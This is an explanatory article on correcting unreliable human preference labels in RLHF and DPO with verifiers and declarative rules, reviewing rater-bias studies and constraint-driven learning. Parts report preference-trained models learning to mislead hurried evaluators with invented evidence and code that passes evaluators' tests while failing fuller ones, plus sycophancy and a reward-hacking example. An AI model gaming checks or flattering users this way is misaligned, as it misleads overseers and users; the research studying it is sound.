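# Using declarative constraints to correct flawed human preference labels

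## Preference labels, checkable rules and what happens when they disagree

Developers of conversational AI systems train them partly on human comparisons. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. That record is a preference label. Some of these labels contradict something that anyone could check, such as a sum, the result of a software test or a written policy. Since about 2007, machine learning researchers have developed ways to write such knowledge as declarative constraints, or rules. A rule states a condition that correct labels or outputs must satisfy, and it is kept separate from the model and the training data. Researchers built these methods for tasks with scarce or unreliable labels, and preference labels, though plentiful, are often unreliable.

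A rater compares two answers to a prompt that asks for the price of twelve pens when three cost 2 dollars. One answer opens warmly, shows its working in numbered steps, multiplies twelve by two and arrives at 24 dollars. The other reads, in full, "12 ÷ 3 × 2 = 8 dollars". The rater prefers the first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this pattern, in which a fluent wrong answer wins the comparison, among the common sources of preference-data error and calls it "confidence bias". A verifier, in this case a program that compares the final figure with 8, would reject the answer the rater chose and accept the other. A model can also serve as a verifier.

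When a preference label and a rule disagree, whoever trains the system has conflicting evidence. They can keep the label, override it (reverse or discard it), or reweight it, which means changing how strongly it counts in training. They need a reason for whichever option they choose, and if they reweight the label, they also need to decide how much weight to give it.

### From a comparison to a training signal

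Raters often record both which answer they prefer and how strongly they prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five-point scales, with a tie in the middle, and eight-point scales, which don't allow ties. Training usually keeps only which answer won. Many datasets also hold a single judgement per pair, so a mistaken label can't be corrected by majority vote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) usually collected one label per comparison in order to cover more comparisons, although its labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time. Where three labels were available, taking the most common one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

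To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimize, most systems use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

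When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. With a 2-point lead, the better answer's chance rises to about 88%. The model therefore already allows for the worse answer winning sometimes, though less often as the gap widens.

A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores from preference labels. Write $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small on average over the dataset:

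$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. In the formula, $y_w$ is whichever answer the rater picked, whether or not it is true. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the labels directly and derives each answer's score from the language model itself:

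$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely than it was. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this implied score put in:

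$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each gradient step on this loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaled by the weight $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is large when the model's current ranking of the two answers contradicts the label. Suppose the model already scores the correct pen answer 2 points above the wrong one. Under a correct label the weight is 0.12, because little remains to learn. Under the rater's reversed label it is 0.88, and the step raises the probability of the wrong answer and lowers that of the correct one. The wrong label here gets about seven times the weight of a correct one because the model had ranked the answers correctly. The reward-model loss has the same property. Rafailov and colleagues had good reason to include the weight, since a version without it could make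 the language model degenerate, but it assumes that the label is reliable. The central criticism in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) is that DPO treats every observed preference as reliable and so passes the errors on to the model.

One reversed label among many does limited harm. If many raters judged the pens and 30% of them chose the wrong answer, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores would still put the correct answer ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. If 60% chose it, the scores would put the wrong answer ahead by about 0.41 points, and collecting more labels would only make that estimate more precise, so it matters why raters go wrong.

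### Slips, shared biases and differences of taste

Some odd labels are accidents, made when the rater clicked the wrong button, misread the instructions or was in a hurry. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, class these as annotation errors and note that training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces can reduce them. If these errors are independent across raters and favour neither side, they mostly cancel out as the dataset grows.

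A bias that many raters share does not cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the reason for one possible bias, a shift in judgement caused by stressful working conditions. They let the hidden score depend on the rater's state $s$, so that the reward model learns from an average over states:

$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

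If raters' states, such as stress, vary around a stable centre, they add noise that fades with more data, but a persistent bias in one direction survives averaging even when every rater works independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect. Their algebra does not depend on stress and applies equally to a shared liking for confident prose.

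*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured leanings that human annotators share, using 2,500 examples from a dataset behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Reward models relied on such cues more than people did. In pairs written to differ mainly in one stylistic feature, the features studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human one.

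Simulation also suggests that systematic errors do more damage than random ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained models to predict human ratings and then corrupted the ratings. The models still explained more than half of the variance in preferences with random noise in 30% of the ratings, but less than 40% with systematic distortions at 50% contamination. The two figures are not directly comparable because the contamination levels differ.

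A shared leaning is sometimes justified, however. A list, for example, may really be clearer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for flattery in three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. A rule that marked down every agreeable answer would reverse many good labels. A liking for structure or warmth becomes an error when it outweighs something that should have decided the comparison, as it did with the pens.

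Many apparent mistakes are differences of taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets and found that raters diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, with some assigned more than one. Preferred length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous prompts were a cause in about a fifth of each. One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitated a database terminal waiting for input. Neither rater is wrong in this case, so a constraint should not change either one's label.

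Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, were a factor in 14% and 24% of the two samples. Raters had missed them or disagreed about how much they mattered. Checkable rules can help most with these disagreements, which are a minority of the total. Standard reward models do not separate them from the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed.

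Telling an error from a legitimate difference usually takes extra information. *VariErr NLI* (2024) got it from the raters, who labeled how two sentences relate logically. They explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations held up. A label counted as an error if it failed review by the rater who gave it. The pens example doesn't need this step because checking the sum settles which figure is right, although it doesn't show whether the rater made a slip or was swayed by the style.

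### What constraints cover

Declarative constraints began as simple background knowledge. *Machine Learning with World Knowledge* (Song and Roth, 2017) gives two examples from language processing: a sentence should contain a verb and a noun, and "pp." in a bibliography marks page numbers. A program can apply the second rule even if no labelled example shows it. For preference data, it helps to sort constraints by what they are about.

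A verifier can check the simplest rules by looking at a single answer. Such a rule might require that the final figure be 8, that the code pass its unit tests, or, in an example from Lambert, that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish start with the letter g. A verdict on one answer does not by itself conflict with a preference label, because a label compares two answers.

A human label can conflict with the rule that a correct answer should be preferred to an incorrect one. Developers already use this rule to create labels. Lambert describes mathematics datasets in which the chosen answer is a correct solution and the rejected answer is an incorrect one, with no rater involved. The rule applies only when exactly one of the two answers passes the check. If both pass or both fail, the human label is the only evidence of which answer is better.

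Other constraints apply across a set of labels. If A is better than B, then B is not better than A, and if B is also better than C, then A should be better than C. These rules need no verifier, so they apply to poems as well as arithmetic problems. Unlike the pen rule, however, they can show that labels conflict but not which label is wrong. There may be no wrong label, because two raters with different tastes can honestly disagree about whether A is better than B. Lambert also notes that measured preferences may not be transitive, although the second rule assumes they are.

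A constraint can also apply to an average over a dataset, for instance by requiring that labels favour the correct answer in at least 95% of the pairs that contain exactly one correct answer. This allows for exceptions without specifying them in advance. It suits a designer who trusts the rule in general but not enough to let it decide any single label.

Any of these kinds of constraint can be hard, meaning no solution may break it, or soft, meaning a solution may break it at a stated penalty. Somebody has to choose the penalty for a soft constraint, and that choice can matter as much as the rule.

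A constraint of any form can settle only what it checks. The verifier shows that 8 is correct and 24 is not, but it doesn't show that the terse answer is better, since a bare line of arithmetic may be little help to a pupil who asked how to work such problems out. Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones is a separate judgement about priorities, usually a sound one, that a person has made and written down. A rater who picks the more instructive of two wrong solutions has made no mistake. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternative shown, not correct in any absolute sense.

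Checks can also be wrong. A test of only the final figure misses faulty reasoning, so it will pass a solution in which two errors cancel out. A verifier can also accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). For example, a verifier that searches for the digit 8 will reject "eight dollars". If the verifier can override labels, a false negative like this can turn a good label into a bad one.

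### KL divergence and expectation-maximization

Weighing a rule against a rater's choice requires probabilities. Many methods assume there is a correct label that nobody observes directly, called the latent true label, and treat the rater's choice as noisy evidence of it. In the pens example, either the fluent answer is better or the terse one is. Suppose that raters are right 70% of the time and that, before anyone votes, both answers are equally likely to be better. After one vote for the fluent answer, the probability that it is better is 0.7, and the probability that the terse one is better is 0.3. This distribution, updated to reflect the vote, is called the posterior.

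Now add a constraint: the correct answer must have a probability of at least 0.9. Many distributions satisfy it, and a method needs some way to pick one. The usual choice is the one closest to the posterior, with closeness measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $q$ and an old one $p$ over the possible labels $z$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

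The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. Shifting the pen posterior to an even split gives a divergence of 0.09. Shifting it to 0.9 for the terse answer gives 0.79, to 0.95 gives 0.96, and to certainty gives 1.20. The rule requires at least 0.9, so the closest distribution that obeys it gives the terse answer exactly 0.9. Replacing a posterior with the closest distribution that obeys the rule is called a projection. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives 1.03 instead of 0.79.

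Ordinary preference training also uses KL divergence, as a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. This penalty is unrelated to whether a label is right.

The 70% figure was an assumption, and in practice nobody knows how reliable the raters are. Counting their mistakes requires the true labels, which are also unknown, and estimating those labels requires knowing the raters' reliability. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess about reliability and alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current guess to compute the posterior over the true labels. The M-step then revises the guess, treating the posteriors as fractional counts.

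Suppose three equally reliable raters judge ten pairs. They agree on six and split two to one on four. Starting from a reliability of 0.7, the E-step calculates that the majority has a 93% chance of being right on a unanimous pair and a 70% chance on a split one. The expected share of correct votes among all thirty is then 0.78, which becomes the new reliability. The next round raises it to 0.83, and it settles near 0.84. At that value, the algorithm assigns a probability of more than 99% to the majority's choice on each unanimous pair.

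That confidence comes only from the raters' agreement. Had the algorithm started from a reliability of 0.3, it would have settled near 0.16, meaning that the raters were usually wrong, and fitted the votes exactly as well. If all three raters had wrongly preferred the fluent pen answer, EM would have labeled it the better answer with near certainty. A constraint adds evidence from outside the votes. Posterior regularization, one of the methods that Song and Roth survey, applies the constraint in the E-step by projecting the posterior onto the distributions that satisfy the rule, and leaves the M-step unchanged.

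### A 2016 proposal for overseeing AI systems

The idea of supervising AI systems through such rules predates current language-model training. The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system when careful human evaluation is too expensive to apply to every example. It suggested, among other approaches, distant supervision, in which people supply aggregate facts about a system's decisions, or noisy hints about the correct evaluation, instead of judging decisions one at a time. It drew its examples from weakly supervised learning, including generalized expectation criteria, which let a user state a population-level fact, such as that sentences contain at least one noun on average, and DeepDive, which generates many weak labels from each rule a user writes.

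The agenda left open how to extend these methods to agents, whose feedback is interactive and whose training examples may not be independent. It also described a drawback of relying on checks that are easy to run. A cleaning robot's user cares whether the office would be judged clean after a few hours of inspection, but training may have to rely on a simpler check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug.

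## Experiments in which people preferred wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes language models' answers look better to a hurried evaluator without making them more accurate. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of unit tests, 34 on average. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 computing and engineering students who knew Python. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program,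 could run the programs on their own test cases, and earned more for correct judgements. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after preference training without knowing which were which.

The rewards used in training imitated human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues built one reward model from people's judgements of similar arguments and another from general preference votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests.

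After training, evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while the outputs' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
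| Reading, general preference votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, the trained reading model's arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

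The errors were largely shared. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. In the programming data, evaluators must often have misjudged the same programs, because their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49).

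Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers, using the answer key and the full set of unit tests as the reward. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the reward that imitated human judgments. However, the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good ones.

The test was hard, and the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, and evaluators got over 40% of the reading questions wrong even before the models received preference training. The error rates therefore describe people who have to judge answers they can't fully check. Wen and colleagues argue that this situation is common, since much crowdsourced feedback comes from untrained, anonymous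 users who may spend a minute on a comparison.

### Confident wording and agreeable falsehoods

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied one feature of the outputs, whereas Wen and colleagues let training produce whatever persuaded people. They had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to use a cautious and uncertain tone, and others an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowd workers then marked the errors in 1,500 outputs and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of these outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

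The researchers found factual errors in 20.3% of answers written without a tone instruction, while the crowd found them in 4.3%. The figures were 12.5% and 7.1% for cautious answers, and 24.6% and 2.2% for authoritative ones. The crowd reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing. With about 60 checked answers per style, the difference in true error rates between cautious and authoritative answers also rests on few cases. The crowd's undercount of errors is much larger and appears in every style. Crowd workers share this error, since it moves in a predictable direction when only the instruction about tone changes.

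An earlier experiment in the same paper makes inattention an unlikely cause. Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, and workers rated them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But when another group of workers scored 900 outputs for overall quality, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal did. If a preference label based on such scores favors an answer with a factual error, the rater may have missed the error or may have noticed it and considered it minor.

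People may also reward sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held fixed. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

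Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Because GPT-4 judged truthfulness and nobody checked the answers against the facts, the analysis shows a tendency common to the dataset's raters but not how often they were wrong.

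Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested people on 266 popular misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only ten percent of their brains. For each, five crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and one that endorsed it, without looking anything up. Workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Their errors were therefore concentrated on the harder misconceptions, where asking more people helps least.

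The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had told a model to deceive and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Ordinary model answers would probably mislead raters less often. The researchers also warned that a few of the supposed misconceptions might be true.

Later work on sycophancy has mostly measured models instead of raters. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the field and concluded that it does not evaluate how people perceive sycophantic answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did so. This fits the idea that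 human preferences encourage the habit but doesn't prove it, because the further training also included imitating example answers.

### How much error a majority vote removes

Raters' individual accuracy is not enough to determine whether collecting more labels will help. If each rater is right 75% of the time, their mistakes are independent and every question is equally hard, the majority of five will be right about 90% of the time. If instead all raters are right on the same 75% of questions and wrong on the rest, the majority will be right 75% of the time, no matter how many raters vote.

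Real raters fall between these extremes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, 475 crowd workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Individual workers, who could search the web, matched the labels of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 verdicts, raised this to 80.6%.

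Voting therefore removed about a fifth of the error, but it would have removed roughly three fifths if the workers' mistakes had been independent. The comparison is approximate because the number of verdicts varied and workers chose from several categories that the researchers later reduced to two. But the gap is large, which means many workers misjudged the same sentences. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

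Those workers were judging single sentences against known facts. Preference votes often have no correct answer, but some still look random. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes cast on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) from April to July 2025. In more than 1,000 cases the prompt was only a greeting, such as "hi there", and the two replies often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time. Even a considered vote may not reflect which answer is more accurate. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected over 12,000 votes on models that search the web, treats the preferred answer only as the one that suited the user better.

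Hiring experts changes the labels, but it is harder to tell whether it corrects them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A bias shared within one group could explain this, but so could chance. If all four raters were equally good and each independently picked the worse answer 18% of the time, the two groups would still pick opposite winners on about 9% of such pairs, ignoring ties.

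The two experts on a pair also gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. MultiPref has no answer key, so these figures include both mistakes and differences of taste. When Jha used the labels to rank six models, the experts and the crowd produced the same order because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Reward models learn from individual pairs, where the differences cancel out less.

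Removing a few bad raters is unlikely to solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently each annotator in the PluriHarms dataset judged items on the same theme. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no split between reliable and unreliable annotators.

### Time, expertise and assistance

People can also be very reliable. Wen and colleagues took their answer key for the reading task from panels of three to five people who had no time limit. Using this key assumes that such panels are usually right, which is reasonable when the answer is in the passage and the reader has time to find it.

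Expertise helped in a small check reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). The researchers took 50 of the comparisons that their ten best models most often got wrong in RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. They collected three judgements of each from senior doctoral students who specialized in language processing. The majority judgement matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time, so almost all the errors were the models'. A program that overrode the human label whenever several strong models disagreed with it would have made the data worse. Models may do better than people in mathematics and coding, where *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes language models as more reliable than human annotators, although it gives no error rate for the humans.

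Practice also improved accuracy. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of crowd workers after the workers had gained experience, individual accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, a larger gain than the first round had achieved by combining five or six verdicts per sentence.

Help from an AI system had mixed results, depending on the kind of help. Jain and colleagues tested it on 280 sentences where their AI rater had low confidence. Showing workers only the web searches and quotations that the AI had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the AI had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. If every rater sees the same mistaken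 verdict, raters who would otherwise have judged independently can all make the same error. Among the more practised workers, the quotations made no significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy overall.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a similar weakness in people who reviewed AI-generated labels. Reviewers let more errors through when they had to correct any label they reported as wrong. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

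Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the workers' majority verdict otherwise. This was right 89.3% of the time with unaided workers and 91.3% when the workers could see the AI's quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The gain depended on the AI being less accurate when it was less confident. On the sentences that went to people, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority 71.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

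## Constraint-driven learning on citations and advertisements

*Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) uses written rules to make up for a shortage of human labels. The method trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses the model and the rules together to label a larger pool of text, and then trains on the result. It treats the human labels as correct, so the rules override only the model's guesses. The experiments are still relevant to preference labels because they compare hard rules with soft ones, and rules used in training with rules used at prediction time.

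The experiments used two kinds of text: bibliographic citations and Craigslist apartment advertisements. A program had to split each citation into fields such as author, title and date, and each advertisement into fields such as size, rent and neighbourhood. People had labelled 500 citations and 302 advertisements, and thousands more of each had no labels.

The model was a hidden Markov model (HMM), which assigns a field to each token, here a word or punctuation mark. It learns how often each field follows another and how often each word appears in each field, and then picks the most probable sequence of fields. Because it looks only at neighbouring fields, it can't represent a rule such as "each field appears at most once". An HMM trained on 30 labelled citations split one entry like this:

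| Field | Correct text | Text the HMM assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Lars Ole Andersen. | Lars Ole Andersen. Program analysis and |
| Title | Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language. | specialization for the |
| Editor | (none) | C |
| Book title | (none) | programming language |
| Technical report | PhD thesis, | . PhD thesis, |
| Institution | DIKU, University of Copenhagen, | DIKU, University of Copenhagen, May |
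| Date | May 1994. | 1994. |

The HMM changed fields after "and", "the", "C" and "May". One of Chang and colleagues' rules allows a change only at a punctuation mark. All nine words of the title must then share a field, so a single word such as "C" can no longer be labelled as an editor on its own. With this rule added, the same HMM labelled the whole entry correctly.

Other simple rules were that a citation starts with an author or editor, that four digits beginning with 19 or 20 are a date, and that the word "parking" in an advertisement describes a feature. Chang and colleagues noted that every rule held for the vast majority of the data, but that some correct labellings broke some of the rules.

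### The score and the training loop

To combine the model with the rules, the method gives each possible labelling $y$ of a text $x$ a score:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \lambda \cdot F(x,y) - \sum_i \rho_i \, d_i(x,y)$$

The first term is the model's own score. $F$ describes the text and its labelling, $\lambda$ holds the learned weights, and their product is a log-probability for an HMM. In the second term, $d_i$ is the labelling's distance from satisfying rule $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the penalty per unit of distance, which is infinite for a hard rule.

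Ideally, the distance is the smallest number of tokens whose field would have to change to satisfy the rule. If four words with no punctuation between them are labelled author, author, date, date, the distance is two. Computing this for every rule takes a lot of computation, so Chang and colleagues counted violations from left to right, which gives one in this example. They preferred a count to a yes-or-no measure because a labelling that had to break a rule once could otherwise break it again without further penalty.

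In effect, the penalty for each breach divided a labelling's probability by 10,000 for citations and by 10 for advertisements. The faulty labelling in the table breaks the punctuation rule at least four times, so to be chosen over the correct one, it would have to be more than $10^{16}$ times as probable under the HMM.

Training then proceeds in four steps:

1. Train an HMM on the labelled examples, ignoring the rules. Call its weights $\lambda_0$.
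2. For each unlabelled text, find the $K$ labellings with the highest scores, penalties included.
3. Train a new HMM on these labellings as if they were all correct.
4. Mix the two sets of weights, $\lambda = \gamma\lambda_0 + (1-\gamma)\lambda_{\text{new}}$, and return to step 2 with the result.

Chang and colleagues ran five rounds on 1,000 unlabelled texts, relabelling every text each time. Step 2 uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial labellings as it moves through a text, so it can miss the best full labelling. They set $\gamma$ to 0.1, which gives the original model a tenth of the weight. They used 0.9 with the same formula in a longer treatment of the method, *Structured learning with constrained conditional models* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2012), and did not explain the difference.

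Keeping several labellings per text was meant to limit the effect of a bad correction, since a constraint violation can often be repaired in more than one way. In practice, keeping 50 gave almost the same accuracy as keeping one. The loop resembles expectation-maximization, but step 2 selects labellings, whereas the E-step would compute a posterior. Step 3 weights all 50 equally, even when the first is much more probable than the others.

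The method uses human labels only in step 1, and nothing in the loop changes them. If a person's labelling of a citation broke a rule, the model learned from it anyway. On preference data, the same method would label new pairs of answers under the rules and leave the raters' labels unchanged. To correct a suspect label this way, a developer would first have to delete it and treat the pair as unlabelled. That would override the rater completely, because the formula has no term for treating a human label as partial evidence.

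### Results with few labels and with many

Chang and colleagues measured the share of tokens assigned the right field in 100 test examples, averaged over five randomly chosen training sets. With 20 labelled citations and no rules at prediction time, ordinary supervised training reached 70.1% accuracy. Training the model on its own guesses without any rules raised this to 72.4%, and mixing the original model back in raised it to 75.0%. The full method, which added the rules during training, reached 79.4%, so the rules accounted for a little under half of the total gain.

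With 300 labelled citations, the model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.7% when it trained on its own guesses without rules, because it learned the mistakes in those guesses. Mixing in the original model, which was trained on human labels, raised accuracy to 87.1%, and adding the rules raised it to 88.2%. Most of the recovery therefore came from the original model.

A few rules mattered much more than the rest. In the 2012 experiments with five labelled examples, Chang and colleagues tested each rule alone as a hard constraint. The punctuation rule raised accuracy on citations from 64.6% to 71.2%, about half the gain from the complete set of rules. On advertisements, it produced about four fifths of the complete set's gain. The rule that a citation starts with an author or editor made almost no difference.

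### Hard rules and soft rules

Chang and colleagues compared hard and soft rules using an HMM trained on 100 labelled advertisements, with no relabelling. The model scored 76.3% without rules, 78.7% with an infinite penalty and 80.6% when each violation divided the probability by 10.

Hard rules did worse because correct labels sometimes break them. For example, an advertisement might contain the line "Bright 2 bdrm apartment near the park", where the first four words give the size and the last three give the neighbourhood, with no punctuation between them. A hard punctuation rule forces the whole line into one field, so some words must get the wrong label, however strong the evidence. Under the soft rule, the correct labelling can still be chosen if the HMM assigns it more than 10 times the probability of the best labelling that obeys the rule. The soft rule still prevents a change of field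 without punctuation when the evidence for it is weak.

The 2012 results show the same pattern with the full training loop. On advertisements, soft rules beat hard ones at every training size, by 0.9 points with 5 labelled examples and by 2.4 points with 100. On citations, the two were about equal with 20 labels or fewer, and soft rules led by 1.5 points with 300. Chang and colleagues also tried a structured perceptron, a model that adjusts its weights whenever it makes a wrong prediction. With 100 labelled advertisements, hard rules at prediction time lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 75.3%, while soft rules with learned penalties raised it to 79.4%.

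Those rules were at least mostly true. In *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*, Patel and Damiano (2026) tested what happens when a hard rule is wrong. They used artificial sequences of activities and a search method that, unlike beam search, always finds the best sequence allowed by the rules. An HMM labelled 98.1% of positions correctly with the correct rules and 98.0% without the rules about the order of activities. When two activities in the required order were swapped, every output obeyed the wrong rule and accuracy fell to 92.8%. When two rules contradicted each other, the search returned no output in any of the 150 attempts.

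Comparing a rule with existing labels before enforcing it can reveal that the rule is wrong. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which studies machine-written rules, describes one that allowed only 2% of the labellings permitted by the true rule. The faulty rule excluded most of the labels in the training data, so comparing the two would have made the mistake easy to spot.

### Setting the penalty by hand

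In 2007, Chang and colleagues used fixed penalties instead of learning them from data along with the model's weights, because they saw the rules as knowledge to impose on the model "rather than allowing the data to brush it away". They gave every rule for a given kind of text the same penalty, and took the good results as evidence that rough values are enough.

That evidence supports the differences between rules better than it supports the overall strength of the penalty. Chang and colleagues tuned the shared penalty on a separate set of labelled examples, and it was far stricter for citations than for advertisements. The headline figures don't count these extra labels. In the 2012 experiments, the tuning set held 100 labelled examples, while the best-known comparison used 20 for training.

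By 2012 they had changed their minds and estimated each penalty from the labels:

$$\rho_k = \ln \frac{1-p_k}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of tokens at which the labels break rule $k$. If the labels break a rule at 1% of tokens, its penalty is about 4.6, and the penalty falls as they break the rule more often. This is sensible when the labels are correct, since a rule that correct labels often break deserves less weight.

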